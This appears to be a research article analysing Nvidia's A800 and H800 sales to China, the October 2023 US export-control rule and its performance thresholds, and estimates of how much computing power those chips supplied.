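In August the Financial Times put the 2024 orders at $4 billion. The Journal's figure is $1 billion higher, but the two are compatible. The Journal published almost three months later, and Chinese companies could have ordered more until Nvidia stopped accepting orders in October. Its figure may also cover more buyers, since the FT counted only four companies, while the Journal's source spoke of "major Chinese companies". Neither newspaper broke its total down by chip or by company, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from new orders and how much from a wider count. The Journal's figure probably includes most of the FT's $4 billion, so adding the two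 would count the same orders twice.

Other outlets repeated the claim with slight changes. South China Morning Post's *US chip maker Nvidia’s shares drop after report of cancelled China orders* (2023) gives the value as "up to" $5 billion, although the Journal's source had said more than $5 billion. Lim's *Nvidia wobbles on fear U.S. export rules could force it to cancel* (2023) first describes the chips as planned for delivery in 2023, then correctly as orders for 2024.

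Nvidia warns its shareholders that customers can generally cancel, change or delay orders at short notice and without penalty. If the Chinese orders were on those terms, a company worried about a ban could place large orders at little risk. The $5 billion is therefore an upper limit on what these buyers had committed to, and they might not have bought all of those chips even without the new rule.

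### After the letter

In the quarter to January 2024, China's share of Data Center revenue fell to a mid-single-digit percentage, or about $0.9 billion. *Nvidia’s China sales are down to a ‘mid-single-digit percentage’* (Lim, 2024) quotes Huang as saying that the company had "immediately paused" its sales and "reset" its products for China. Nvidia had begun selling substitutes there, but only in small volumes. It had received no licences to ship the restricted chips to China, so the $0.9 billion can't have included A800s or H800s shipped there legally. It presumably came from networking equipment and slower chips.

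Nvidia's Data Center revenue rose by 27% from the quarter before, even though sales to China fell by about $2 billion. China's share of that revenue dropped from 20% to 5%, while sales to everyone else grew by half, from about $11.6 billion to $17.5 billion. After the letter, an Nvidia spokesman had told the Journal that the company was working to allocate the affected systems to customers in the United States and elsewhere, and those customers evidently wanted them.

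Some products for China would have added to Nvidia's total sales, though. On the results call of 21 November, an analyst asked Kress whether Nvidia's forecast would have been higher without the restrictions, or whether supply was so short that the company could sell the same goods elsewhere. According to MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Q3 2024 Earnings Call Transcript*, she said the forecast could have been "a little higher" because Nvidia was not short of everything it could have sold to China. She didn't name the products. The A800 may have been one of them, since sales of its chip generation were already declining as customers moved to the H100's generation.

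### Stockpiling or ordinary demand

The press often described Chinese purchases in 2023 as stockpiling, which strictly means buying chips earlier or in larger numbers than a company would have if it had not expected a ban. Chinese companies may instead have bought more chips for the same reason as everyone else, because ChatGPT had set off a race to build language models.

If fear of a ban had driven the deliveries, China's share of Nvidia's sales should have risen during the year, since American companies had no such fear, but it didn't rise noticeably. Data Center revenue was 3.4 times as high in the quarter to October as in the quarter to April, so with China's share steady, sales to China grew by about the same factor. However, the range Kress gave is wide enough that she could have called the share consistent even if it rose from 20% to 25%, which would mean that sales to China more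 than quadrupled.

Nvidia's quarterly reports contain a more precise series, revenue by the customer's billing address. The series covers all Nvidia products, including gaming cards as well as AI chips, and its figures for China include Hong Kong.

| Quarter ended | Billed to China | Billed elsewhere | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 April 2023 | $1.59 billion | $5.60 billion | 22% |
| 30 July 2023 | $2.74 billion | $10.77 billion | 20% |
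| 29 October 2023 | $4.03 billion | $14.09 billion | 22% |

Between the first and last of these quarters, revenue billed to China and revenue billed elsewhere both grew by a factor of 2.5. Revenue billed to China grew more slowly up to July, then faster in the last quarter, by 47% compared with 31% elsewhere. If it had also grown by 31% in that quarter, it would have been about $0.4 billion lower. Some of this difference could come from early buying after the June reports of a coming ban, or from early deliveries in October. It could equally come from Nvidia catching up on Chinese orders it had filled slowly in the spring.

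Nvidia warns that the billing address may also differ from the chips' final destination. Billings in Singapore, where customers often order goods for delivery elsewhere, grew from $1.0 billion in the July quarter to $2.7 billion in the October quarter. If a Chinese company ordered through a subsidiary or a server maker outside China, Nvidia's billings for China would not include the purchase.

#### Could the shortage have hidden a rush?

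When a seller is rationing, a buyer's steady share of sales is weaker evidence against a rush of orders than it seems. Suppose Nvidia can make 100 chips, customers elsewhere want 160 and Chinese companies want 40. Nvidia fills half of every order, so China gets 20. Chinese companies then hear of a ban and double their orders to 80. If Nvidia still divides its supply in proportion to orders, China gets 33 chips. But if Nvidia keeps China at its usual fifth, Chinese companies still get 20 and the other 60 they ordered have to wait, so Nvidia's revenue is the same as it would have been without a rush.

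The Journal's account supports the second case. If Nvidia was not giving priority to the A800 and H800, a surge in Chinese orders would mostly have lengthened the queue. The dealers raised their prices in June and July, within days of the first reports of a ban, which shows that the news did increase demand for the available chips.

The clearest sign of precautionary buying is that some Chinese companies talked to Nvidia about buying more L40S chips in the weeks before the October rule, because the industry expected the US government to ban the A800 and H800. The L40S, which Nvidia released in August 2023, is better suited to running models than to training them. It doesn't need CoWoS packaging, so the shortage did not limit its supply in the same way. The new rule also covered the L40S, and the Journal did not report whether the talks had led to any orders.

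#### The case for ordinary demand

The AI boom alone could have produced most of the growth. The large Chinese orders began before any news of a ban, and China's share of Data Center revenue was already 19% in the financial year that ended in January 2023. On the August call, Kress said growth in the latest quarter had been strongest in the United States, where customers did not have to worry about losing access to Nvidia's chips.

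The $5 billion of orders for 2024 looks less extraordinary when compared with deliveries. Nvidia's Data Center sales to China were roughly $3 billion in the quarter to October, so the orders equalled about five months of sales. Chinese customers were waiting three months or more for chips in the spring, and a company that expected such delays would have had to order by the autumn anyway to get chips in early 2024. The comparison is imperfect because the $5 billion covers only major companies, while the sales figure covers every customer and includes networking equipment. Still, buyers who expected to be cut off for years and could order as much as they liked would probably have ordered more.

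The evidence for ordinary demand is therefore strongest for the chips Nvidia delivered, and the evidence for stockpiling is strongest for the orders it never filled. Fear of a ban probably enlarged the 2024 orders, but the letter of 23 October stopped Nvidia from shipping most or all of those chips. Only Nvidia's order book, with the date and size of each Chinese order, could show how much the 2024 orders grew after June 2023, and Nvidia has not published it.

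Even that might not show why the buyers ordered the chips, because one purchase could serve both purposes. Tencent, for example, was developing Hunyuan with the same large stock of chips that Martin Lau described to investors. A company that needed H800s in the summer of 2023 for its next model also had good reason to order more for the model after that.

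## The October 2023 rule that barred both chips

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence for China only if it was fast at both arithmetic and data transfer. The A800 and H800 did not need one because their data links were slower. On 17 October 2023 BIS released an update that removed the transfer-speed condition, so slower links no longer exempted a chip that was fast enough at arithmetic.

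### How the new test works

The Bureau of Industry and Security kept its arithmetic limit of 4,800 but gave the score a name, total processing performance (TPP), and a more careful definition:

`TPP = 2 × multiply-and-add steps per second (in trillions) × bit length`

One step is a multiplication followed by an addition, and these steps make up most of an AI chip's work. The formula includes a factor of two because chipmakers count each step as two operations when they advertise a chip's speed. In practice, TPP is the advertised speed times the bit length. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the rule uses the highest TPP.

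The second measure, performance density, was new. It is the chip's TPP divided by the area of its processor silicon in square millimetres. The area includes only silicon made with modern "non-planar" transistors, which stand up from the surface instead of lying flat, so a manufacturer can't lower the density by adding cheap, older silicon.

For chips designed or marketed for data centres, the two measures combine as follows:

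| TPP | Performance density | Requirement for China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Licence |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Advance notice |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Advance notice |
| All other combinations | | None under this rule |

BIS would review licence applications for China under a presumption of denial, as the law firm Baker McKenzie explains, so the licence requirement was again close to a ban.

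The advance-notice tier required an exporter with a written purchase order to notify BIS before the first shipment. BIS and other agencies then had 25 days to decide whether the sale could go ahead or needed a licence. Military buyers could not use this route. BIS wanted to watch these chips because "a sufficiently well-resourced actor" could still train large AI systems with them.

Chips for uses other than data centers, such as video games, needed neither a license nor advance notice if their total processing performance (TPP) was below 4,800. Above that, exporters only had to give the US government advance notice. This requirement now covered Nvidia's RTX 4090 games card, which has a TPP of about 5,300 and had been exempt under the 2022 rule.

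### What caught the A800 and H800

The A800 does 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and its silicon measures about 826 square millimetres:

`TPP: 312 × 16 = 4,992`

`Performance density: 4,992 ÷ 826 ≈ 6.0`

The H800 does 989 trillion on about 814 square millimetres:

`TPP: 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800`

`Performance density: 15,800 ÷ 814 ≈ 19.4`

Both chips are over the 4,800 limit, which was enough to require a licence, whatever their density.

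Deleting the transfer-speed condition would have been enough to bar the A800 and H800, even if BIS had added nothing in its place. Both chips also exceed the density limit that BIS did add, the A800 only just, and accounts of the rule often give the impression that this limit caught them. Fierce Sensors' *Biden rules would hurt advanced chip sales to China by Nvidia, others* describes BIS as replacing the transfer-speed requirement with a density threshold, then cites an official who told Reuters that the change would halt sales of both chips. CSIS's *Updated October 7 Semiconductor Export Controls* also presents the density limit as a replacement for the transfer-speed condition.

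BIS added the density test to stop a different workaround, in which a buyer combines many smaller chips to match a restricted one. If a manufacturer cut the H800's design into quarters and sold each as a separate chip, each would have a TPP of about 3,960, which is under the limit, but four together would match one H800's processing power. Each quarter would still need a licence because its density would be 19.4, the same as the full chip's. The 2022 rule had also left this gap open because it didn't cover chips that scored under 4,800, however fast their links.

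The rule does not restrict chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 1,600, whatever their performance density, but a buyer would need to connect at least ten of them to match one H800.

The table applies the test to some other Nvidia chips, using the company's advertised speeds.

| Chip | TPP | Area (mm²) | Performance density | Result for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 2,000 | 815 | 2.5 | Free to export |
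| A800 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | Licence needed |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 814 | 19.4 | Licence needed |
| L40S | about 5,900 | 609 | 9.6 | Licence needed |
| L4 | about 1,900 | 294 | 6.6 | Licence needed, because of density alone |

The rule's density test blocked the L4, a small data-centre card for running models. This surprised Patel and colleagues, who wrote that the card was well below the level that even "China hawks" wanted restricted.

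The notice tier covered the most obvious way to keep selling the A800 in China, which was to weaken it slightly. Switching off about 4% of the chip's arithmetic units would have brought its TPP under 4,800 and its density down to about 5.8, just below the limit. The chip would still have needed advance notice, and BIS could have refused it. CSIS calls this tier a "gray zone" and says it was largely aimed at chips like the A800 and H800. To sell the chips in China without asking BIS, Nvidia would have had to cut the A800's arithmetic performance by more than half and the H800's by about 85%.

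### BIS's reasons for dropping the transfer-speed test

In its announcement, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it removed the condition because of public comments, recent technological developments, and its analysis of how the 2022 rule had affected national security.

BIS found that some exempt chips were nearly as good as restricted ones for training AI models. It based this finding on press and other open reporting, public comments and intelligence. It published no measurements, so the rule does not show how much the slower links had hindered Chinese users.

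The public comments were mostly about clarity. One exporter asked BIS how to calculate a chip's total transfer speed across all its inputs and outputs. BIS replied that it "retains this parameter" in the new rule, but neither the legal text that follows nor the press release contains a transfer-speed condition. The reply was probably left over from an earlier draft. If so, BIS was still considering a version with the condition while it was answering comments.

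Officials presented the rule as an update to existing controls. A senior official told reporters on a 16 October call that the changes focused on closing loopholes and on new technical developments, according to Export Compliance Daily. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the goal had not changed, as quoted in Axios' *Biden administration announces new restrictions on exporting AI chips to China* (2023). In remarks published by the trade newsletter WTTL, Thea Kendler, BIS's assistant secretary, called the new rules consistent with those of 2022.

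#### Chinese companies outside China

The update also required a licence to sell restricted chips anywhere in the world to a company that was headquartered in China or had an ultimate parent headquartered there. Until then, a Chinese company could buy an H100 for a data centre in a country that the controls did not cover. BIS cited credible reports that Chinese companies were buying restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries and running data centres abroad.

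The rule left Chinese companies free to rent the use of restricted chips in someone else's data centre. It did ask cloud companies and others to comment on possible requirements, including checks on customers' identities.

### Thirty days became six

The rule reached Nvidia earlier than anyone else:

- **17 October 2023.** BIS released the text. Nvidia told investors the same day that it covered the A800 and H800.
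- **23 October.** The US government told Nvidia that the requirement applied immediately to its fastest data-centre chips.
- **24 October.** Nvidia disclosed the notice in a stock-market filing.
- **25 October.** The Federal Register, the US government's official journal, published the rule.
- **17 November.** The rule took effect for other exporters. BIS's press release had given the date as 16 November.

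Nvidia therefore had six more days to sell the two chips instead of thirty, and lost the right to ship them two days before the rule was officially published.

The notice covered products with a TPP of 4,800 or more that Nvidia designed or marketed for data centres. In its filing, quoted by Tom's Hardware, Nvidia listed the A100, A800, H100, H800 and L40S. The notice did not use performance density, which confirms that TPP was enough to bar the A800 and H800. The L4 and the RTX 4090 fell outside the notice, so the November date still applied to them.

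Export Compliance Daily pointed out that BIS had also restricted Nvidia's chips by letter in August 2022, six weeks before issuing a general rule. The choice in 2023 is harder to explain, because BIS had just decided on a thirty-day delay. One commenter had complained that the 2022 rule caused confusion by taking effect so quickly, and BIS agreed that more time could help companies comply.

The same reply contains the best clue to why BIS changed course for Nvidia. BIS warned that long delays can defeat the purpose of a control, and wrote that a six-month wait in 2022 would have given users in China time to acquire chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers. Nvidia's attempt to ship 2024 orders early was a smaller case of the same problem. This evidence is indirect, because BIS was writing about an earlier rule and a much longer delay.

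### The dispute over the first rule and the delay

Critics say the US government designed the 2022 test badly and that BIS took far too long to fix it, but the evidence is stronger for one complaint than for the other.

Patel and colleagues wrote that companies could "easily" get around the test by releasing chips with slightly less bandwidth. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an attempt to count the country's AI chips, calls the A800 and H800 "barely downgraded" and blames their legality on "poor export control design". These criticisms are largely right, because the test restricted only chips that met both of its conditions, so Nvidia could make whichever cut weakened the chip less.

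BIS officials had expected a redesign to take years. If they had been right, the test would have kept new chips out of China for much longer than a month.

That defence does not justify the delay. BIS issued the replacement rule more than eleven months after the first news of the A800, although former officials told CSIS that people in the government had understood the problem by December 2022. If BIS had dropped the transfer-speed condition that winter, Chinese companies could have bought A800s for a few months at most and might never have legally received an H800.

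On 30 May 2023 Senator Marco Rubio wrote to Raimondo to ask about the "status and progress" of the 2022 rule, which BIS had issued as an interim measure (Rubio 2023).

In its answers to comments, BIS said it had to act fast in 2022 for national security reasons, and that it issued an interim rule and invited comments because it knew there might be unintended effects. It received 43 comments covering 78 topics. It said that over the next year it worked "extensively" with its technical advisory committees on the chip thresholds and held discussions with allied governments.

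All of this took time, but it produced a better rule. The density test, the notice tier and the controls on foreign subsidiaries go well beyond deleting one condition. But BIS could have stopped the A800 without a finished rule by sending Nvidia a letter, as it did in August 2022 and again in October 2023. It may have held back because Nvidia was complying with a test BIS had just published, and banning a compliant chip by private letter would have given every exporter reason to think the published limits meant little. BIS has not explained why it left the two chips on sale in the meantime.

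#### Nvidia's argument against a stricter rule

On Nvidia's results call in August 2023, Colette Kress told investors that the existing controls were "achieving the intended result", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Continues to Warn Against Stronger China Chip Controls*. She also repeated her June warning that a ban would mean a permanent loss for US industry. When the new rule came out, a chip-industry trade group similarly argued that broad controls imposed by the United States alone would "encourage overseas customers to look elsewhere".

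Kress's first claim is weak because Nvidia had a strong commercial interest in keeping the controls unchanged, and two months later BIS reached the opposite conclusion about how well they worked.

The warning about a permanent loss is more serious. Kress had said the damage would come in the long run, so Nvidia's sales growth after the ban doesn't disprove her warning. BIS acknowledged in the rule that its restrictions might give Chinese suppliers an opening, and promised to monitor them. ChinaTalk later estimated that Huawei had supplied about 1.25 million Ascend 910B and 910C chips to Chinese customers. That business had barely begun when Kress spoke.

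It is unclear how much of that growth came from the ban. The Chinese leadership had made a domestic chip industry a top technology priority in 2020, as Rubio's letter noted, and would have supported Huawei anyway. The export controls gave Chinese companies a reason to buy domestic chips.

### Raimondo's warning and the next chip

Nvidia responded to the new rule much as it had to the first, by designing three more chips for China. At a defence conference in California on 2 December 2023, Raimondo said that if a company redesigned a chip around a particular limit and it still let China do AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day" (quoted in Martin (2023), *'We cannot let China get these chips'*). She also asked Congress for more money for BIS, comparing its $200 million budget to the cost of a few fighter jets. The small budget may have contributed to the slow response to the A800, though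 Raimondo did not say so.

Nvidia replied that it was following the government's "clear guidelines" and working on products that complied with them, according to Tom's Hardware's *US govt warns that sanctions swerving GPUs will fall under their control* (2023). The Economist's *Why America's controls on sales of AI tech to China are so leaky* called Raimondo's threat "bombastic", given that her department had taken a year to close the previous workaround.

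The most important of the three new chips was the H20. Patel and colleagues had predicted in October that Nvidia could not get around the new limits and would have to go back to something like the V100. They were nearly right about arithmetic, since the H20 has a TPP of about 2,370, only slightly more than the V100's and just under the 2,400 at which a chip of its density would have needed advance notice. Nvidia kept the H100's large piece of silicon but used only a fraction of its arithmetic capacity, which also lowered the density to about 2.9.

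But they had also predicted that no chip within the limits could run large models efficiently, and the H20 showed that this was wrong. The new test measured arithmetic speed and chip area but not memory speed. A model answers a query one token at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's active parameters from memory, which often takes longer than the calculations. The H20 has faster memory than the H100, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better for answering queries, despite having about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed. Nvidia was able to sell the H20 in China until April 2025, sixteen months after Raimondo's warning.

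## How many chips and how much computing power reached China

By the best current estimate, Nvidia sold about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s in China, together equivalent to about 155,000 H100s. ChinaTalk published these totals in 2026, using data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI chips and computing power. Nvidia has never published sales figures for either chip, so Epoch AI infers them from the company's revenue.

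### The estimate by quarter

The table shows the group's estimates as of January 2026. The ranges in brackets are 90% confidence intervals, meaning the group thinks each range has a 90% chance of containing the true figure.

| Period | A800s | H800s | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2022 | 28,100 (21,500–36,500) | None | 8,900 |
| January–March 2023 | 29,300 (22,400–38,100) | 7,400 (6,000–9,300) | 16,600 |
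| April–June 2023 | 26,200 (20,100–34,300) | 32,300 (26,000–39,800) | 40,500 |
| July–September 2023 | 28,400 (21,900–37,100) | 56,800 (45,700–70,300) | 65,700 |
| October 2023 | 9,100 (7,000–11,800) | 20,000 (16,100–24,800) | 22,800 |
| Total | 121,100 | 116,400 | 154,600 |

Adding the low ends and the high ends separately gives a range of 123,000 to 194,000 H100-equivalents. This range is probably a little too wide, because the total would reach either end only if every figure in the table were wrong in the same direction.

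The H800 supplied three quarters of the computing power. Only about 9,000 H100-equivalents had arrived by the end of 2022, so on these figures a ban at the start of 2023 would have kept out about 94% of the total. A ban at the start of July, when the Wall Street Journal had reported that one might come, would have kept out about 57%.

### From revenue to chips

Epoch AI starts with Nvidia's compute revenue, which is Data Center revenue without networking equipment. In fiscal 2024 this was $38.9 billion, or 82% of Data Center revenue. The group assumes 95% to 99% of it came from hardware and the rest from software and cloud services. It assigns about a fifth of the money to the A800 and H800, since China accounted for 19% of Data Center sales while the two chips were legal to export there. Then it splits that amount between the two chips and divides each part by an assumed price of $10,000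 to $15,000 for an A800 and $25,000 to $35,000 for an H800.

Nvidia's financial quarters don't match calendar quarters, so the group assumes a constant rate of sales within each one to get the calendar figures. Reversing that step gives about 28,500 A800s and 62,700 H800s for the quarter that ended on 29 October 2023. The method can then be followed from both ends, using 97% for the hardware share and the middle of each price range:

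`Revenue: $14.5 billion × 82% × 97% × 19% ≈ $2.2 billion`

`Chips: 28,500 × $12,200 + 62,700 × $29,600 ≈ $2.2 billion`

Because the rate is constant, the October row in the table is a proportional share of the August-to-October total, so it is not evidence of how many chips Nvidia rushed to ship before the government's letter of 23 October.

#### The prices

The A800 price comes largely from the Financial Times story about the $5 billion of orders, which implied about $10,000 per chip. Epoch AI set the top of the range at $15,000 partly because Nvidia sells some chips inside complete servers, which brings in more revenue per chip.

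For the H800, the group used the reported launch price of 2 million yuan (about $280,000) for an eight-chip server. This was close to SemiAnalysis's figure of $270,000 for an H100 server, so the group gave the H800 and H100 the same price range. It judged the higher street prices, which reached $69,000 per H800, almost certainly unrepresentative.

As a rough check on Epoch AI's price ranges, TrendForce (2023) put the average price of the H100 and H800 in May 2023 at 2 to 2.5 times that of the A100 and A800. The midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges give a ratio of 2.4, which is consistent with this. But if large customers paid $10,000 for an A800, TrendForce's ratio would put the H800 at $20,000 to $25,000, at or below the bottom of Epoch AI's assumed range. At lower prices, the same revenue would mean more chips.

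#### How the method did elsewhere

Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million H100s and H200s (a version of the H100 with more memory) and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China. Epoch AI's model estimates 4.3 million H100s and H200s, about 8% higher than Huang's figure, and about 2.5 million Blackwell chips, about 15% lower.

These results suggest that dividing revenue by price works reasonably well. But because Huang left out China, they don't test the two assumptions that matter most for the A800 and H800, which are China's share of the revenue and the split between the chips. Nvidia told investors roughly how quickly the H100 generation was replacing the A100's, but didn't say how quickly this was happening in China.

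### Checking the total against revenue

Nvidia's Data Center revenue in the three quarters to October 2023 was $29.1 billion. Colette Kress put China's share at 20% to 25%, which implies sales of $5.8 billion to $7.3 billion, including networking equipment. At the typical prices listed in Epoch AI's data table, $12,000 for an A800 and $30,000 for an H800, the chips it counted were worth $4.9 billion in total. The two estimates seem to agree well after allowing for some networking sales.

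The chip count and the revenue figure cover slightly different periods, though. About 41,000 of the A800s belong to the quarter that ended in January 2023, before the three quarters in the revenue figure. Without them, the chips were worth about $4.4 billion. The narrower estimate of Nvidia's Data Center sales to China, based on its annual figures, was $5.7 billion, or $4.7 billion after removing 18% for networking. The two amounts are still within about 5% of each other.

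The group calculated the chip counts from the same revenue, so this agreement doesn't independently confirm them. It would reveal an arithmetic mistake, but not whether the prices or the split between the two chips are right. For example, about 370,000 A800s and no H800s would also come to $4.4 billion.

Server market figures are a better test of Epoch AI's estimate because they aren't derived from Nvidia's accounts. The research firm IDC put China's market for GPU servers at $8.7 billion in 2023, according to Zhitong Finance's *IDC* (2024). Epoch AI's estimate for that year is about 209,000 chips, enough for 26,000 eight-chip servers. Even if all of these had cost as much as an H800 server, the total would have been $7.3 billion. The remaining $1.4 billion could have been spent on servers with other GPUs.

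The IDC figure also implies a rough upper limit of about 250,000 H800s, the number Chinese buyers would have received if they had spent all $8.7 billion on H800 servers at $280,000 each. This rules out very high counts, but it is too imprecise to decide between estimates such as 100,000 and 150,000.

### What other analysts counted

On 24 October 2023, the day after the government's letter, Patel and colleagues wrote that Nvidia had shipped "hundreds of thousands of units" of the A800 and H800 to China. Epoch AI's combined total of about 237,000 fits that description, but the description is broad enough to fit a much higher total, such as 400,000.

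#### Omdia's figures by customer

The research firm Omdia estimated that in 2023 Tencent bought 50,000 H800s, Baidu 30,000 and Alibaba 25,000, according to Wallstreetcn's *Who grabbed the most NVIDIA GPUs this year?* (2023). It estimated that Microsoft and Meta each bought 150,000 H100s. The article has no figure for ByteDance. The Information published Omdia's chart after showing it to chip experts and AI developers, who said it looked "directionally accurate".

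The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia sold half a million H100 AI GPUs in Q3* presents Omdia's customer figures as sales for a single quarter, which is almost certainly a misreading. Omdia estimated that Nvidia sold nearly 500,000 A100s and H100s that quarter, but the nine customers named in the two articles bought 595,000 chips between them, and Nvidia had many other customers. Wallstreetcn's description of the figures as purchases for the year is more plausible.

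The three Chinese companies' purchases add up to 105,000 H800s. Epoch AI's central estimate for all of China is 116,000, which would leave only 11,000 for ByteDance, 01.AI, DeepSeek and everyone else. SemiAnalysis thought DeepSeek alone had about 10,000.

Epoch AI's A800 count also looks low. It puts the number of A800s that reached China in 2023 at 93,000, but the Financial Times reported that four companies had ordered 100,000 for delivery that year, and the Wall Street Journal later reported that Nvidia had delivered its Chinese orders for 2023.

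Both sets of purchases can fit within Nvidia's revenue if the prices were low. At the midpoints of Epoch AI's price ranges, 105,000 H800s and 100,000 A800s would cost $4.3 billion, almost everything China spent on the two chips in the nine months to October. At $25,000 per H800 and $10,000 per A800, they would cost $3.6 billion, leaving about $800 million for other buyers. These lower prices are believable because the largest customers usually pay the least. If the Omdia and newspaper figures are right, the true total is probably somewhat above 155,000 H100-equivalents.

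However, Omdia's numbers may be too high. It estimated nearly 500,000 chips worldwide for the quarter to October, while Epoch AI's data show about 425,000, even with the A800 and H800 included. Omdia may also have counted chips that it expected Chinese companies to receive in November and December, after the ban. Tencent's purchases are especially hard to explain, because 50,000 H800s at $30,000 each would have cost $1.5 billion, and Tencent reported $900 million of operating capital expenditure for the third quarter. It would have needed to buy heavily in other quarters as well.

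#### TrendForce's 6.3%

*NVIDIA Experiences Strong Cloud AI Demand but Faces Challenges in China* (Kung, 2023), a TrendForce note, projected that ByteDance, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent would together account for about 6.3% of the world's shipments of high-end AI servers in 2023. That total includes servers with AMD chips or with custom chips like Google's. China's share of Nvidia's sales, a different measure that covers every Chinese customer, was about three times as high.

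TrendForce's note does not give the world total needed to convert 6.3% into a number of chips. DigiTimes projected about 172,000 high-end AI servers worldwide in 2023. On that total, the four companies would have received about 10,800 servers, or 87,000 chips at eight per server. Epoch AI's data contain about 2.3 million Nvidia and Google chips for the year, 6.3% of which is about 145,000.

Both results are below the 205,000 chips suggested by Omdia and the Financial Times, so TrendForce's share is evidence for a lower total. The evidence is weak because the result changes by two thirds depending on which world total is used. The firms also define "high-end server" differently, and not every server holds eight chips.

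### What would change the estimate

The next table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects the totals. The rows for China's share and the mix of chips apply only to the three quarters from February to October 2023, because the H800 was not yet on the market in the previous quarter.

| Assumption | A800s | H800s | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's central estimate | 121,000 | 116,000 | 155,000 |
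| Low prices ($10,000 and $25,000) | 148,000 | 138,000 | 184,000 |
| High prices ($15,000 and $35,000) | 99,000 | 98,000 | 130,000 |
| China's share 18% | 117,000 | 110,000 | 147,000 |
| China's share 21% | 130,000 | 129,000 | 170,000 |
| All the money spent on H800s | 41,000 | 149,000 | 162,000 |
| All the money spent on A800s | 402,000 | None | 127,000 |

As with the orders for 2024, the number of chips depends heavily on the mix of A800s and H800s, but the computing power does not, so the estimate of computing power is more reliable than either chip count. Prices affect that estimate more than the mix does.

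The table leaves out some possible errors. For example, Epoch AI assumes that Chinese companies bought no other Nvidia data-centre GPUs, such as the less powerful L40. If they spent 10% of their money on such chips, the A800 and H800 totals should be about 10% lower.

Epoch AI notes that Nvidia may have sold some A800s and H800s outside China, but those sales would not inflate Epoch AI's counts, which start from Chinese purchases. The counts could miss chips that Chinese companies bought through other countries, and no public source shows how common such purchases were.

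The 21% row in the table already allows for any early shipments in October 2023, since China's share of revenue includes them.

A chip can also reach its user weeks or months after Nvidia records the sale. Kung expected Chinese companies to keep buying existing stocks of A800s and H800s after the ban. Those chips belong in the 2023 total, even if some didn't reach a data centre until 2024.

### The total in proportion

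ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies can use computing power equal to about 2.8 million H100s, including what they rent abroad. The table breaks down this total by source.

| Source | H100-equivalents | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| A800s and H800s | 155,000 | 5% |
| H20s | 224,000 | 8% |
| A100s bought before the 2022 controls | 62,000 | 2% |
| AMD chips bought legally | 22,000 | 1% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 16% |
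| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 32% |
| Chips abroad, used remotely | 1,026,000 | 36% |

The A800 and H800 account for about a third of the computing power that China has bought legally from foreign companies since 2020. Their share of all the computing power China can use is much harder to estimate because the total is so uncertain. ChinaTalk's 90% range for that total is 1.8 million to 4.8 million, which would put the two chips' share between about 3% and 9%.

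Smuggling alone has probably supplied China with several times as much computing power as the A800s and H800s. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that about 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Even the low end is nearly twice the A800 and H800 total. In November 2026, 600,000 H200s were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, so the A800s and H800s together have about a quarter of that stock's computing power.

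These comparisons use a later and much larger market, so they understate how much the chips mattered when they arrived. Epoch AI's data cover about 1.6 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from early 2022 to the end of 2023, counting only Nvidia's and Google's chips. The A800 and H800 made up about a tenth of that. By the time ChinaTalk was writing, the world total had grown to about 20 million, and the two chips' share had fallen below 1%.

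A larger number of chips can provide less computing power. Tencent and ByteDance each bought about 230,000 Hopper chips in 2024, according to Omdia estimates in Fortune (2024). Together, that is nearly twice the number of A800s and H800s that all of China received before the ban. But the only Hopper chip these companies could buy without a US licence in 2024 was the H20, which has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed. If all 460,000 were H20s, they had the computing power of about 69,000 H100s, less than half that of the A800s and H800s.

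### What an H100-equivalent leaves out

Epoch AI calls the unit an imperfect proxy for real performance. The unit ignores the H800's slower links, for example. If H800s took 10% longer than H100s on average for the same work, the 116,000 in China would have matched about 106,000 H100s.

The unit also does not account for memory speed, the H20's main strength. An A800 counts as 0.32 of an H100 but reads from memory about 60% as fast as an H100. An H20 counts as only 0.15 but reads about 20% faster than an H100. If the unit measured memory speed instead, the A800 and H800 would make up about 9% of the computing power that China has legally bought from abroad, and the H20 would make up more than 80%. The one-third share is therefore a better guide to training models than to running finished ones.

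The total also doesn't measure how many chips were running. The group tries to count chips that are ready to install, some of which may wait before going into service, and it doesn't subtract chips that have since failed or been retired.

A national total can also overstate how much computing power any one company had. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, less than 2% of the estimated total of 116,000. At the same speed per chip, all of them together could have trained it in a day, but they belonged to many owners and no network connected them.
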